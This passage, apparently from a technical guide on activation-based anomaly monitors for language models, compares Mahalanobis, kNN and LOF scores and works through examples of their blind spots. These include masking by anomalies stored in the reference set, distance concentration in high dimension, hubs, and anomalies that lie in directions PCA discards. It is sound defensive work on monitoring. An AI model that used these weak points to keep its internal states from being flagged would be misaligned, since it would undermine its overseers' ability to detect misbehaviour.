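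Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, call an anomaly surrounded by normal data "enclosed". A global score with a separate mean for each cluster catches this anomaly too, because its distance of 5 exceeds the threshold of 2.4. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the normal points form a ring and the anomalies sit at its centre. The fix for a global score is less obvious here, because the ring does not divide into natural clusters and its mean is exactly where the anomalies are. Both kNN distance and LOF detect them easily.

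### Beside a long, thin cluster

Now the reference set is a single cluster with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, and the new activation is at (0, 0.6). It lies six vertical standard deviations above the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 6, which is over the threshold of 2.4.

The kNN distance misses the new activation. The middle of the cluster is crowded, with about 40 reference points per unit of length, so the new activation's ten nearest neighbours are within about 0.59. The points are sparser towards the ends, so normal activations there have larger kNN distances, which raise the threshold to about 0.86. An activation above the middle of the cluster would have to be almost nine vertical standard deviations away before kNN flagged it. Whitening the activations first solves the problem here by raising the new activation's kNN distance to about 3.8 and lowering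 the threshold to about 0.6.

In this example, the second entry alone reveals the anomaly, since no normal activation has a value near 0.6 there. Rotating all the data by 45 degrees would move the anomaly to about (−0.42, 0.42). Each entry would then have a standard deviation of about 7, so both values would be ordinary and only their combination would be unusual. Bouman and colleagues call this a multivariate or dependency anomaly. Rotation doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance or the kNN distance, so the Mahalanobis distance would still catch the anomaly and the kNN distance would still miss it.

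Real anomalies do not always lie in low-variance directions. In EleutherAI's plots, Alice and Bob differed along the direction of greatest variation, where kNN distance does not have the disadvantage it has in low-variance directions.

### Near a tight cluster, with a loose one elsewhere

The third reference set has 500 points in a tight cluster at the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 500 in a loose cluster at (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 1. The new activation is at (0.6, 0), six standard deviations from the centre of the tight cluster.

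A single Gaussian misses the activation, whose squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean is 0.76, compared with an average of 2 for the reference points. A model with a separate mean for each cluster but a shared covariance also misses it. The shared standard deviation is 0.71, far too wide for the tight cluster, so the activation scores 0.6/0.71, or 0.84, against a threshold of about 3.0. Using a separate covariance for each cluster catches it, with a score of 6 against a threshold of 2.4.

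kNN distance misses the anomaly near the tight cluster but LOF catches it, as with the six points on a line. The anomaly's tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.41 away, below the kNN threshold of about 0.6, but its LOF is between 5 and 6.

This is a typical local anomaly. Bouman and colleagues, following Breunig and colleagues, define a global anomaly as a point where the density is low compared with the whole dataset, and a local anomaly as one where it is low compared with nearby normal regions. They add that local anomalies are hard to catch partly because detectors estimate density imperfectly, often using distance as a stand-in. In the third example, for instance, the true density of normal activations at (0.6, 0) is about one ten-millionth, which is very low by any standard. The kNN formula gives 0.019, more than a hundred thousand times too high, because the circle that holds ten neighbours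 reaches into the tight cluster.

Increasing the reference set to 10,000 points while keeping k at 10 lowers the activation's kNN distance to about 0.32, but it lowers the threshold further, to about 0.2, so kNN catches the anomaly. Whether an anomaly is "local" in practice therefore depends partly on the size of the reference set.

The table below gives each score for the three anomalies, with the 95% threshold in brackets.

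| Score | Between two clusters | Beside a thin cluster | Near a tight cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, single mean | 0 (2.2), missed | 6 (2.4), caught | 0.87 (2.5), missed |
| Mahalanobis, mean per cluster, shared covariance | 5 (2.4), caught | 6 (2.4), caught | 0.84 (3.0), missed |
| Mahalanobis, mean and covariance per cluster | 5 (2.4), caught | 6 (2.4), caught | 6 (2.4), caught |
| kNN distance | 2.8 (0.8), caught | 0.59 (0.86), missed | 0.41 (0.6), missed |
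| LOF | about 3 (below 2), caught | about 3 (below 2), caught | 5 to 6 (below 2), caught |

LOF catches all three anomalies. It catches the thin-cluster one because it compares that activation with the crowded middle of the cluster and ignores the sparse ends. The global score with a separate covariance for each cluster does equally well, but it requires knowing the clusters and having enough data to estimate each covariance. LOF looks like the safest choice in these examples, but they make it look better than it is because every reference set in them is clean.

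### Anomalies inside the reference set

Suppose a builder collects a reference set from user traffic, and fifteen of the prompts use the same trick. In two dimensions, the activations might be 985 normal points centered on the origin, with a standard deviation of 1, and 15 anomalies centered on (0, 6), with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new prompt using the trick produces an activation at (0, 6).

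Both kNN distance and LOF can miss an anomaly whose ten nearest neighbours are all stored anomalies. In this example, the anomaly's kNN distance is about 0.15, below the median of about 0.2 for normal activations, so it looks more ordinary than most normal inputs. Its LOF is close to 1 because the density around it is similar to the density around its neighbours. Similar anomalies hide one another in this way, which researchers call masking.

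The single-mean Mahalanobis distance still catches the new activation. The fifteen anomalies shift the mean up by 0.09 and raise the vertical standard deviation from 1 to about 1.23. This lowers the new activation's score from 6 to 4.8, which is still far above the threshold.

Global scores can also miss clustered anomalies. If a share ε of the reference set forms a cluster at a distance δ from the normal points, it adds ε(1 − ε)δ² to the variance in that direction. Moving the anomalies further out therefore increases the standard deviation along with the distance, and their Mahalanobis distance can never exceed √((1 − ε)/ε). This limit is about 8 with 1.5% contamination, 3 with 10%, and 2.4 with 15%, which is about the usual threshold in two dimensions. A local score with k = 10 can miss fifteen anomalies in a thousand, whereas a single-mean score can still detect roughly ten times as many.

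A larger k helps the kNN distance catch grouped anomalies, as the condition in Gu and colleagues' theorem implies. With k = 50, the new activation's 50th-nearest neighbour is in the normal cluster, so its kNN distance rises to about 4.3. LOF can still miss the anomaly if k is only slightly larger than the group, because most of the neighbours are still anomalies with low densities of their own, which keeps the ratio down. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, LOF tended to accept some members of a distant group of anomalies, while the other methods they tried, including nearest-neighbour distance, did not.

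### Results on 52 real datasets

Bouman and colleagues tested how often such situations arise in practice. They ran 33 anomaly detection algorithms on 52 tables of real measurements, from medical records to network traffic. Each algorithm scored the same data it had been fitted to, anomalies included. Because a user without labelled anomalies could not tune the settings, they averaged each algorithm's AUROC over a range of sensible settings (k from 5 to 29 for kNN and LOF) rather than tuning them.

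They then grouped the datasets by which algorithms did well on them, after dropping those where nearly every algorithm was close to chance. Two groups emerged. LOF and similar methods did comparatively well on 17 datasets, which Bouman and colleagues called local, and a large family of other methods did well on 32, which they called global. One dataset fitted neither group. The mean AUROCs for the most relevant algorithms were:

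| Algorithm | 17 local datasets | 32 global datasets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, average distance to k neighbours | 0.737 | 0.755 | 0.741 |
| kNN, distance to the k-th neighbour | 0.722 | 0.770 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.710 | 0.650 | 0.664 |
| Robust Mahalanobis distance (MCD) | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.762 |
| LOF | 0.695 | 0.580 | 0.617 |
| Extended isolation forest | 0.646 | 0.849 | 0.770 |

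MCD (minimum covariance determinant) is a Mahalanobis distance that computes the mean and covariance from only the most compact part of the data, here 60% to 90%, so that outliers affect them less. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each point is isolated, and gives high scores to points that need few splits. The extended version allows slanted splits.

kNN won on the local datasets and the extended isolation forest on the global ones, and Bouman and colleagues suggest that these two algorithms are enough for data of this kind. They recommend the forest when the user doesn't know which type of anomaly to expect. The gaps between kNN and MCD are modest in both groups. No algorithm beat MCD by a statistically significant margin on the local datasets, or kNN on the global ones.

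LOF performed badly overall. Even on the local datasets, where it should have had the advantage, it did worse than both forms of kNN and slightly worse than MCD. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern on 23 real datasets, where LOF was the only one of six methods that fell behind the rest.

Masking probably explains much of this. Bouman and colleagues note that an earlier comparison ranked LOF among the best methods, and they attribute the difference to the small share of anomalies in that comparison's data. Their study includes two datasets built from the same source, one with local anomalies and one with global anomalies, and the results fit this explanation. In the local version, 10 of 6,723 points are anomalies, and LOF and kNN both reach an AUROC of 0.98, while MCD reaches 0.74. In the global version, 90 of 808 points are anomalies, and LOF drops to 0.72, while kNN stays at 0.98 and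 MCD rises to 0.91. The two versions differ in both the type and the share of anomalies, so the effects of each can't be separated.

A network-traffic dataset called http is a starker example. Only 0.39% of its 567,498 rows are anomalies, but that is 2,211 rows, far more than the 29 neighbours that kNN used at most. The AUROC was 0.37 for LOF and 0.15 for kNN, which means that kNN gave the anomaly the lower score in 85% of pairs of one anomaly and one normal row. MCD had an AUROC of 1.00. Most of the anomalies were exact copies of one another, which is about the worst case for a local score. An earlier version of the study, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), removed duplicate rows from every dataset, which left only 72 of the 2,211 anomalies.

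That earlier version, which compared 32 algorithms and classed 12 datasets as local, also reached a different conclusion. It recommended the distance to the k-th neighbour as the best general choice. kNN still performed best on the local datasets and the extended isolation forest on the global ones, so these two results seem more reliable than the overall ranking.

The division into local and global datasets is partly circular, because Bouman and colleagues derived it from the algorithms' performance, so it is no surprise that local methods do better on "local" datasets. Benchmarks with artificial anomalies avoid this problem because their makers choose the anomaly type in advance. *ADBench* (2022) produces local anomalies by fitting a Gaussian mixture to normal data and then drawing points with a covariance five times as large. For clustered anomalies, it multiplies the means by five instead,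 which moves whole groups of points away from the normal data. According to the summary of the results in *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), nearest-neighbour and local-density methods were particularly effective on local anomalies, while methods based on projections and variance found clustered anomalies more reliably. No unsupervised method was significantly better than the rest overall. These results agree with the worked examples and with the effect of masking.

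### Why tables are only a partial guide to activations

The most important difference between Bouman and colleagues' benchmark and activation monitoring is the reference set. The benchmarked algorithms had to find anomalies in data that already contained them, sometimes in more than 30% of the rows, whereas an activation monitor has a separate reference set. If someone has checked that set well, masking mostly disappears, and LOF may do considerably better than it did on the benchmark's tabular datasets. If the builder stored unlabelled traffic without checking it, the benchmark results better indicate how poorly LOF may perform.

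Activations also have many more dimensions than most of these datasets. Only four of the 52 have more than 100 columns, so the ranking may not hold for activations. Gu and colleagues tested a few larger datasets. On one with 4,970 columns, LOF reached an AUROC of 0.68, kNN 0.57 and the ordinary isolation forest 0.50, which is chance. LOF also led on two datasets with 617 columns. These results go against the overall ranking on smaller tables, but three datasets are too few to establish a rule.

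Each column of a table usually has its own meaning, such as blood pressure or packet size, and an anomaly may appear as an extreme value in one column. In a neural network, a meaningful quantity is often spread over many entries of the activation, so methods that score each entry separately lose some of their advantage. A classifier's activations also tend to cluster by class, so the first worked example is especially relevant to them.

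Bouman and colleagues leave text and images to future work. They say that the local group may roughly correspond to data with several clusters, and the global group to data with one. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues more broadly that current benchmarks do not reflect how much anomalies vary across applications, and proposes testing methods on scenarios that share an application's relevant features. For a monitor, those features would include a separate reference set and the kind of anomaly the operator fears.

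### Checking which case applies

A builder can find out a good deal from normal activations alone, before seeing any anomaly.

To look for clusters, the builder can split the reference set into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm and measure how much variance remains within the groups along the line joining their centres. Cutting a single Gaussian in half at its mean leaves 36% of the variance in that direction, so a result far below 36% means a single mean is unsafe to use. In the first example, the split leaves 1/26, or 4%. With many dimensions, an algorithm can find a split that leaves little variance by chance, so the builder should choose the split on one half of the data and measure the variance on the other half. Repeating the split inside each group shows whether there are more than two clusters.

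If there are clusters, the builder can next compare their spread by setting one 95% threshold on all normal inputs together and counting the false alarms in each cluster. Clusters with the same covariance should each have a false alarm rate of about 5%. In the third example, kNN distance and the shared-covariance score both flag about 10% of the loose cluster and almost none of the tight one. This imbalance is a sign that anomalies near the tight cluster will be missed. The builder can use LOF, set a separate threshold for each cluster, or, with enough data, estimate separate covariances.

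The variances along the principal directions show whether a few directions dominate. In the second example, they are 100 and 0.01, so the first direction contributes practically all of the squared Euclidean distance between two normal points. In such cases, raw kNN distance is nearly insensitive to the other directions, and the builder should use a Mahalanobis distance or whiten the activations before searching for neighbours.

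Small groups of stored anomalies are harder to find, but comparing kNN distances at different values of k can expose them. In the contaminated reference set above, raising k from 10 to 50 roughly doubles the kNN distance of a typical normal point, from about 0.2 to 0.45. For the fifteen anomalies, it rises almost thirtyfold, from about 0.15 to 4.3. The builder should read the inputs with the largest jumps before deleting any of them, because a rare but legitimate kind of input will produce the same jump.

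## What high dimension does to both kinds of score

The worked examples so far used activations with two entries, but a language model's activations have several thousand. In so many dimensions, the distances between normal activations can become nearly equal, so a displacement that would be obvious in two dimensions may barely change either kind of score.

### Nearly equal distances

If activations have 4,096 independent entries, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the difference between two of them has variance 2 in every entry. The squared distance therefore averages 8,192, and the distance is about 90.5, with a standard deviation of only about 1. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) reviews the general pattern. As the number of dimensions d grows, the average length of a random vector grows as √d, but its standard deviation approaches a constant. The variation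 becomes small relative to the distances, an effect known as distance concentration.

Moving a normal activation by six standard deviations in one direction adds 36 to its average squared distance from the reference points, which raises the typical distance from 90.5 to 90.7. The kNN distance also rises by about 0.2, but its standard deviation across normal inputs is about 0.5. The squared Mahalanobis distance rises by 36 from an average of 4,096, and its standard deviation is √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. Both scores therefore rise by only about 0.4 standard deviations. Each has an AUROC of about 0.61, and a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs detects only about 11% of these anomalies.

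LOF does no better, because the densities it compares are now almost the same everywhere. The displacement raises the LOF score by only about 0.002, so the threshold of 1.5 that worked for six points on a line would never flag anything here. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, warn that a score can rank outliers well even when its absolute values are uninformative. The builder should therefore set the threshold using held-out normal inputs rather than a rule of thumb.

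Keeping only ten dimensions, including the one with the displacement, makes the anomaly easy to detect. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input then averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the same 36 added by the displacement amounts to 8 standard deviations. But it is difficult to choose those ten dimensions without having seen the anomaly.

### Narrow and widespread changes

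Zimek and colleagues argue that distance concentration "is not the main problem". In one of their simulations, the outlier is two standard deviations from the mean in every dimension. Such a point is hardly unusual in one dimension, but in 4,096 dimensions its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4 × 4,096 = 16,384, more than 130 standard deviations above the average for normal points. Extra dimensions make an anomaly easier to detect if it deviates in them and harder to detect if it does not.

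Zimek and colleagues also fix the number of dimensions at 100 and vary how many are relevant, giving the outlier ordinary random values in the rest. Each relevant dimension raises the outlier's squared Mahalanobis distance by 3 on average, because it contributes 4 instead of the usual 1. The squared distance has a standard deviation of about 14, so about 14 of the 100 dimensions have to be relevant before the outlier scores three standard deviations (about 42) above normal.

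A displacement of length δ adds δ² to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which has a standard deviation of √(2d). With 4,096 dimensions, δ must be about 16.5 to raise the score by three standard deviations. That is a very large change in a single direction, but spread evenly over all the entries, it moves each one by only a quarter of a standard deviation. A score over the full activation can therefore detect a slight change everywhere more easily than a large change in one place, though an unusual internal process could cause either.

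### How much data a local score needs

A local score works best when the neighbours are close enough to indicate the density at the new activation. The number of reference activations this takes depends on the intrinsic dimension b, which is the number of directions in which activations vary near a given point and the exponent in Gu and colleagues' theorem. The number of reference activations within a radius r grows roughly as r^b, so the kNN distance is proportional to (k/n)^(1/b), where n is the total number of reference activations. Halving this distance without changing k takes 2^b times as many reference activations, which is four times as many in a plane, 1,024 times as many if b is 10, and about a million times as many if b is 20. A builder with 10,000 activations and an intrinsic dimension of 10 would need about ten million to halve the distance.

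*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) illustrates the problem with 50,000 points scattered evenly in a cube with sides of length 1. To contain ten of them on average, a smaller cube needs sides of length (10/50,000)^(1/d). That length is 0.014 in two dimensions and 0.43 in ten. In the 2,048 dimensions of the paper's example it is 0.996, so the "neighbourhood" spans almost the full range of every dimension.

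The expression (k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√k also appears in Ghosal and colleagues' bound on how well the kNN formula can separate dense normal regions from sparse ones. The estimated difference in density may fall short of the true difference by an amount proportional to this expression. Because the constant is unspecified, the bound can't be used to calculate a minimum reference size. Ghosal and colleagues add that reducing d too far can remove the information that separates normal inputs from anomalies.

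The kNN distance can still rank inputs correctly when the neighbours are far away. In the Gaussian example, with 10,000 reference points and k = 10, the kNN distance is about 88, but it ranks inputs in almost the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. It loses its advantage as a local score, because the neighbours no longer describe a small region around the new activation.

### Hubs

High dimension also affects which reference points become neighbours. Radovanović and colleagues counted how often each of 10,000 random points was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always five. In high dimension, however, a few points, called hubs, have counts in the hundreds, and many have a count of zero. The table gives their results for Gaussian data. Skewness is 0 when the counts are symmetric around their average and large when a few points have very high counts.

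| Dimensions | Skewness of the counts | Correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

Hubs are points that happen to lie slightly closer to the mean, which brings them closer to everything else. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, a typical reference point is 64 from the mean, and a point two standard deviations closer is 62.6 from it. The closer point is about 89.5 from an average activation instead of 90.5. This difference matters because the ten nearest of 10,000 points are only about 2.7 closer than average. The closer point should be among the ten nearest neighbours of about 88 in every 10,000 activations, while the typical point should be among the ten nearest neighbours of fewer than one.

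If most of an activation's neighbours are hubs near the mean, its kNN distance mainly measures how far it is from the centre, as a global score does. Real data often form clusters, and Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs then tend to lie near the cluster means. A kNN detector may therefore behave much like a score that uses the distance to the nearest class mean without correcting for covariance.

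As a result, these scores can miss an outlier at the centre of a cluster. Normal activations in the Gaussian example lie about 61 to 67 from the mean, so one exactly at the mean would be highly unusual. Yet its Mahalanobis distance is 0, its kNN distance is about 62 instead of the usual 88, and its LOF is about 1, so all three scores rate it as normal. A builder can catch such activations by also flagging unusually low Mahalanobis distances.

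Some detectors score a point by how often it appears among other points' nearest neighbours, and flag points with low counts. *CFOF* (2019) explains that this fails in high dimension because most points have very low counts, so the vast majority of the data become outliers with identical scores. The kNN distance and LOF avoid these ties because they use distances, but a few hubs can still influence the scores of many inputs.

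A builder can measure hubness on the reference set. *GICDM* (2026) describes two measures. The first takes the 1% of points that appear most often in other points' lists of k nearest neighbours, and gives their average number of appearances relative to k. The second is the share of points that appear in no other point's list. Both rise with dimension for Gaussian data. If the first is high, the builder should read the inputs behind the biggest hubs, since a mistake among them would affect many scores.

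### Estimating the covariance from too few activations

A global score needs a covariance matrix rather than close neighbours. If each activation has 4,096 entries, a reference set of 4,096 activations or fewer has no variation in at least one direction. The estimated covariance matrix is then singular, meaning it has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

With slightly more activations, the inverse can be computed but is still unreliable. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the builder has 5,000 samples. By chance, the samples vary too little in some directions and too much in others. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result in random matrix theory, the estimated variances range from about 0.009 to 3.6. In the direction with the smallest estimate, the Mahalanobis distance multiplies a squared deviation by 1/0.009, or about 111, when the correct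 factor is 1.

The activations used to estimate the covariance hide this error. Their squared distances always average about d, here 4,096, and none can exceed about 5,000. New normal activations average roughly

d × n/(n − d) = 4,096 × 5,000/904, or about 22,700,

which is 5.5 times as much. A threshold based on the fitted activations would flag practically every new normal input, so the builder must set it on activations that had no part in estimating the covariance.

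Held-back activations correct the threshold but not the score. Noise in the covariance also reduces the separation between anomalies and normal activations, multiplying it on average by √(1 − d/n). With 5,000 samples this factor is 0.43, so the six-standard-deviation anomaly moves the score by 0.17 standard deviations instead of 0.4. With ten samples per dimension, about 41,000 in all, the factor is 0.95 and the loss is small. These figures assume independent samples. Tokens from the same prompt resemble one another, so a million tokens from a thousand prompts give a less accurate estimate of the covariance than a million unrelated tokens.

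### Shrinkage

The usual remedy for a noisy covariance is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance S with a simpler matrix:

Σ_α = (1 − α)S + αvI.

Here v is the average variance over all entries, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Shrinkage moves every estimated variance towards v and leaves the principal directions unchanged. With α = 0.1, the smallest estimate in the example rises from 0.009 to about 0.11, and its multiplier falls from 111 to about 9. The shrunk matrix is also invertible for any α above 0, even with fewer samples than dimensions.

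Shrinkage makes the score less sensitive in directions where the variance really is small. Suppose the true variance in one direction is 0.01 and the average is 1. An anomaly six standard deviations out in that direction is displaced by only 0.6. With the true covariance, it adds 36 to the squared distance. With α = 0.1, the variance used becomes 0.109, and the anomaly adds only 3.3. At α = 1, the score is the Euclidean distance from the mean.

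A builder can choose α without examples of anomalies by computing the Gaussian likelihood of held-out normal activations at several values and keeping the α with the highest likelihood. The Ledoit–Wolf formula is faster. It estimates the α that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, but the score uses the inverse, for which a different α may be better. Shrinking towards a diagonal matrix that keeps each entry's variance is safer when some entries vary far more than others.

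### Real activations vary in fewer directions

The Gaussian example is close to a worst case because all 4,096 entries vary independently. In real data, many entries depend on one another. Von Brünken and Zimek note that intrinsic dimension explains distance concentration better than the number of entries does, and Radovanović and colleagues found the same for hubs. Across 50 real datasets, the skewness of neighbour counts correlated at 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of columns. When Radovanović and colleagues shuffled each column separately, which destroys the dependence between columns, hubs became much more pronounced in most of the high-dimensional datasets. In one dataset with 216 columns and an intrinsic dimension of about 8, the skewness rose from 0.8 to 5.5.

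Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances to neighbours. If the density is roughly constant near a point, a ball that contains twice as many points has a radius 2^(1/b) times as large. The estimate is therefore

b ≈ log 2 / log(r_k / r_{k/2}),

where r_k and r_{k/2} are the distances to the k-th neighbour and to the one halfway down the list. If r_k is 7% larger than r_{k/2}, b is about 10. An estimator called GRIDE applies the same idea to the whole distribution of such ratios.

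Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at the last token of multiple-choice prompts in 28 open-weight models. The estimates were low compared with the number of entries, and they typically rose through the early layers and fell again in the later ones. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and put the intrinsic dimension at 1% to 3% of the number of entries, or 10 to 30 for activations with 1,000 entries. Activations from varied user traffic might have a higher intrinsic dimension than those from the single-format prompts that Joshi and colleagues used.

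Outliers are much easier to detect when activations have an intrinsic dimension of 20 than when they vary in 4,096 independent dimensions. For Gaussian activations that vary in only 20 directions, the distance between two activations is about 6.2 with a standard deviation of about 1, so near and far neighbours differ clearly in distance. A six-standard-deviation displacement in one of those directions raises the squared Mahalanobis distance by 5.7 standard deviations. But even in 20 dimensions, halving the kNN distance takes a million times as many activations.

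Low intrinsic dimension helps local scores more directly than global ones. Points on a circle vary in one direction near any point, but a covariance needs two directions to describe the whole circle. Activations may lie on a curved surface of this kind. In models without extremely large entries, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that hundreds of principal directions were needed to account for 50% to 90% of the variance, far more than the estimates of intrinsic dimension. A Mahalanobis distance depends on all of those directions, while a kNN distance with enough data depends mainly on the few directions in which activations vary locally.

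These estimates depend heavily on the reference set and on k. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) cut off 10,000 Wikipedia passages at a noun and recorded Qwen3-8B's 4,096-entry activation at that noun. They varied the number of distinct nouns from 1 to 10,000. In the early and middle layers, an activation's nearest neighbours almost all came from passages ending in the same noun, as long as the set had enough of them. With 100 nouns and 100 passages for each, an estimate with k = 64 therefore describes how one noun's activations vary with context, while an estimate with k = 256 describes differences between nouns.

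The choice of k can even reverse a comparison. Adding distinct nouns lowered the estimated intrinsic dimension when there were few and raised it when there were many. Nouns also had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in an ordinary sample, but a lower one when Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type and 400 passages per word. They also cite a 2026 report by Schulte and Rügamer that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. The published figures are good evidence that activations vary in far fewer than thousands of directions, but they are not reliable enough for calculating a precise reference size.

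The grouping by final word can also cause false alarms, since a new prompt may have a large kNN distance only because no reference prompt ends in the same word. This effect should be weaker in the final layers, where the share of neighbours with the same noun fell to about 0.2 to 0.4 for the more varied sets. Ending every prompt with the same token would avoid much of the problem.

Intrinsic dimension varies between prompts too. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measured it over the tokens of each prompt and found that it was higher when the next token was harder for the model to predict and when the tokens were shuffled. If activations from unpredictable text also lie farther apart, harmless but unusual prompts could have larger kNN distances than routine ones, and a single threshold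 would produce more false alarms on them.

### Very large entries and a common direction

Transformers add a further difficulty because, unlike independent Gaussian entries, a few entries of the residual stream can exceed the normal range by orders of magnitude. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) describes these massive activations as well documented. *Model Internal Sleuthing* measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, in the final layers. In models with very large entries in the middle layers, one or two principal directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

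As with the long, thin cluster, a dominant direction largely determines the raw kNN distance, while the Mahalanobis distance corrects for it. However, shrinkage towards the average variance can undo this correction. If one entry has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, the average variance is about 245, so α = 0.1 adds about 24.5 to the variance in every direction, which hides smaller differences in variance among the other entries. Standardising each entry first, or shrinking towards the covariance matrix's own diagonal, prevents this.

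Very large entries may also appear on only some tokens, which causes a different problem for the global score. Suppose an entry equals 8,000 on the first token of every 100-token prompt and stays near 0 on the rest. Over all tokens, its mean is 80 and its standard deviation is about 800. An anomalous value of 500 on a later token is then only about half a standard deviation from the mean, so the Mahalanobis distance misses it. A kNN detector catches it by comparing it with other later tokens, whose values are near 0. Leaving the first token out of the reference set allows the global score to catch it too.

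*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes the usual massive activation as an outlier in a fixed entry on the start token, and tests whether a change of architecture removes it. In models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, a separate protected channel for the model's answer did not remove the outlier, which reappeared inside that channel. Pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger. Choosing a later layer may not avoid the problem either, because massive activations emerged in early layers and persisted through the residual stream in the GPT and Pythia models that *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examined.

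An entry that is large but constant across activations gives them a strong common direction but adds no variance. It cancels out when a detector subtracts one activation from another, so it affects neither the raw kNN distance nor the Mahalanobis distance, but it does affect length normalisation. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, with the individual parts perpendicular to the shared vector and to one another. The cosine similarity between any two activations is then 9/10, even though their individual parts are unrelated. Because the shared vector accounts for most of each activation's length, dividing by that length leaves most of the differences in the length of the individual parts. Subtracting the reference mean before normalising removes the shared vector.

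Activations also tend to be concentrated in fewer entries when the input is harder. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the squared length of the final layer's last-token activation comes from its largest 10% of entries. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average share rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems, with a correlation above 0.89 across five difficulty levels. Adding wrong answer options, contradictory information or a longer context had a similar effect in other Qwen2.5 models. The trend was clear for whole datasets, but noisy for single inputs and weaker in intermediate layers. A detector whose reference set contains only easy questions may therefore give higher scores to hard but normal questions, especially if it uses the final layer.

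## Reducing and rescaling activations before scoring

Before scoring activations, a builder can rescale their directions or keep only some of those directions. The builder estimates this transformation from the reference set alone and must apply it to both that set and every new activation. The options range from a line of code to training another network.

### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts the reference mean from every activation. This does not change the kNN or Mahalanobis distance, but it removes the shared vector that distorts length normalisation. Principal component analysis (PCA) also needs centring, because otherwise the first direction may point towards the mean.

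Per-coordinate scaling divides each entry by its standard deviation over the reference set. The Mahalanobis distance again stays the same, because scaling also changes the covariance to match. The raw kNN distance can change a lot, because a few very large entries no longer dominate it.

Dividing each entry by its standard deviation helps only when some entries vary more than others. In the rotated version of the long, thin cluster, both entries have a standard deviation of about 7, so scaling shrinks all distances by about the same factor and kNN still misses the anomaly. If an entry hardly varies in the reference set, dividing by its near-zero standard deviation can turn rounding error into the largest term in the distance, so the divisor needs a minimum value.

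### Whitening

Whitening also removes correlations. It replaces z with

w = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ),

where Σ^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ⁻¹. The squared Euclidean distance between two whitened activations, w_z and w_x, is then

‖w_z − w_x‖² = (z − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − x).

Euclidean kNN on whitened activations is therefore a local score in the Mahalanobis metric. It compares z with its nearest reference points and measures each distance in standard deviations. In the earlier example of two entries with a correlation of 0.9, two activations that differ by (1, 1) are 1.03 apart after whitening, and two that differ by (1, −1) are 4.47 apart.

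Full-rank whitening leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. The whitened reference set has mean 0 and the identity matrix as its covariance, so the new squared distance is ‖w‖², which equals M(z). The same holds for any invertible matrix A, since

(Az − Aμ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Az − Aμ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Whether whitening helps kNN depends on which direction the anomaly lies in. Suppose 20 directions have variance 1 and the other 4,076 have variance 0.0001. The squared distance between two normal activations averages about 41. A displacement of six standard deviations adds 36 to this along a high-variance direction, but only 0.0036 along a low-variance one. After whitening, either displacement adds 36 to an average of 8,192. Whitening therefore makes kNN slightly more sensitive in the 4,076 low-variance directions and much less sensitive in the other 20. Whitening with a shrunk covariance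 is a compromise between full whitening and none.

When activations form clusters, using their total covariance as Σ can shrink the distance between clusters relative to the spread in other directions. For example, two clusters centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a total variance of 26 along the line joining them. Whitening brings the centres from 10 units apart to about 2, while the spread in the perpendicular direction stays at 1. If class labels are available, using the pooled within-class covariance avoids this.

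### PCA and the directions it discards

PCA orders the principal directions by variance and keeps the first q. This removes the last d − q terms from the sum in a Mahalanobis distance. It barely changes raw kNN distances between normal activations, because each direction contributes to their average squared distance in proportion to its variance, so keeping 95% of the variance keeps 95% of that average. PCA can therefore speed up a raw kNN search, but without whitening it does little to separate distances that are nearly equal.

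The main risk of PCA is that it keeps the directions in which normal activations vary most, while an anomaly may differ in a direction that PCA drops. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 3 in the first direction and 0.2 in the second. The first direction then has 99.6% of the variance, so almost any rule for choosing components would keep it and drop the second.

| Activation | Full squared Mahalanobis distance | Using the kept direction only | Length of the discarded part |
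|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, at (6, 0.1) | 4.25 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Anomaly at (3, 2) | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly at (15, 0) | 25 | 25 | 0 |

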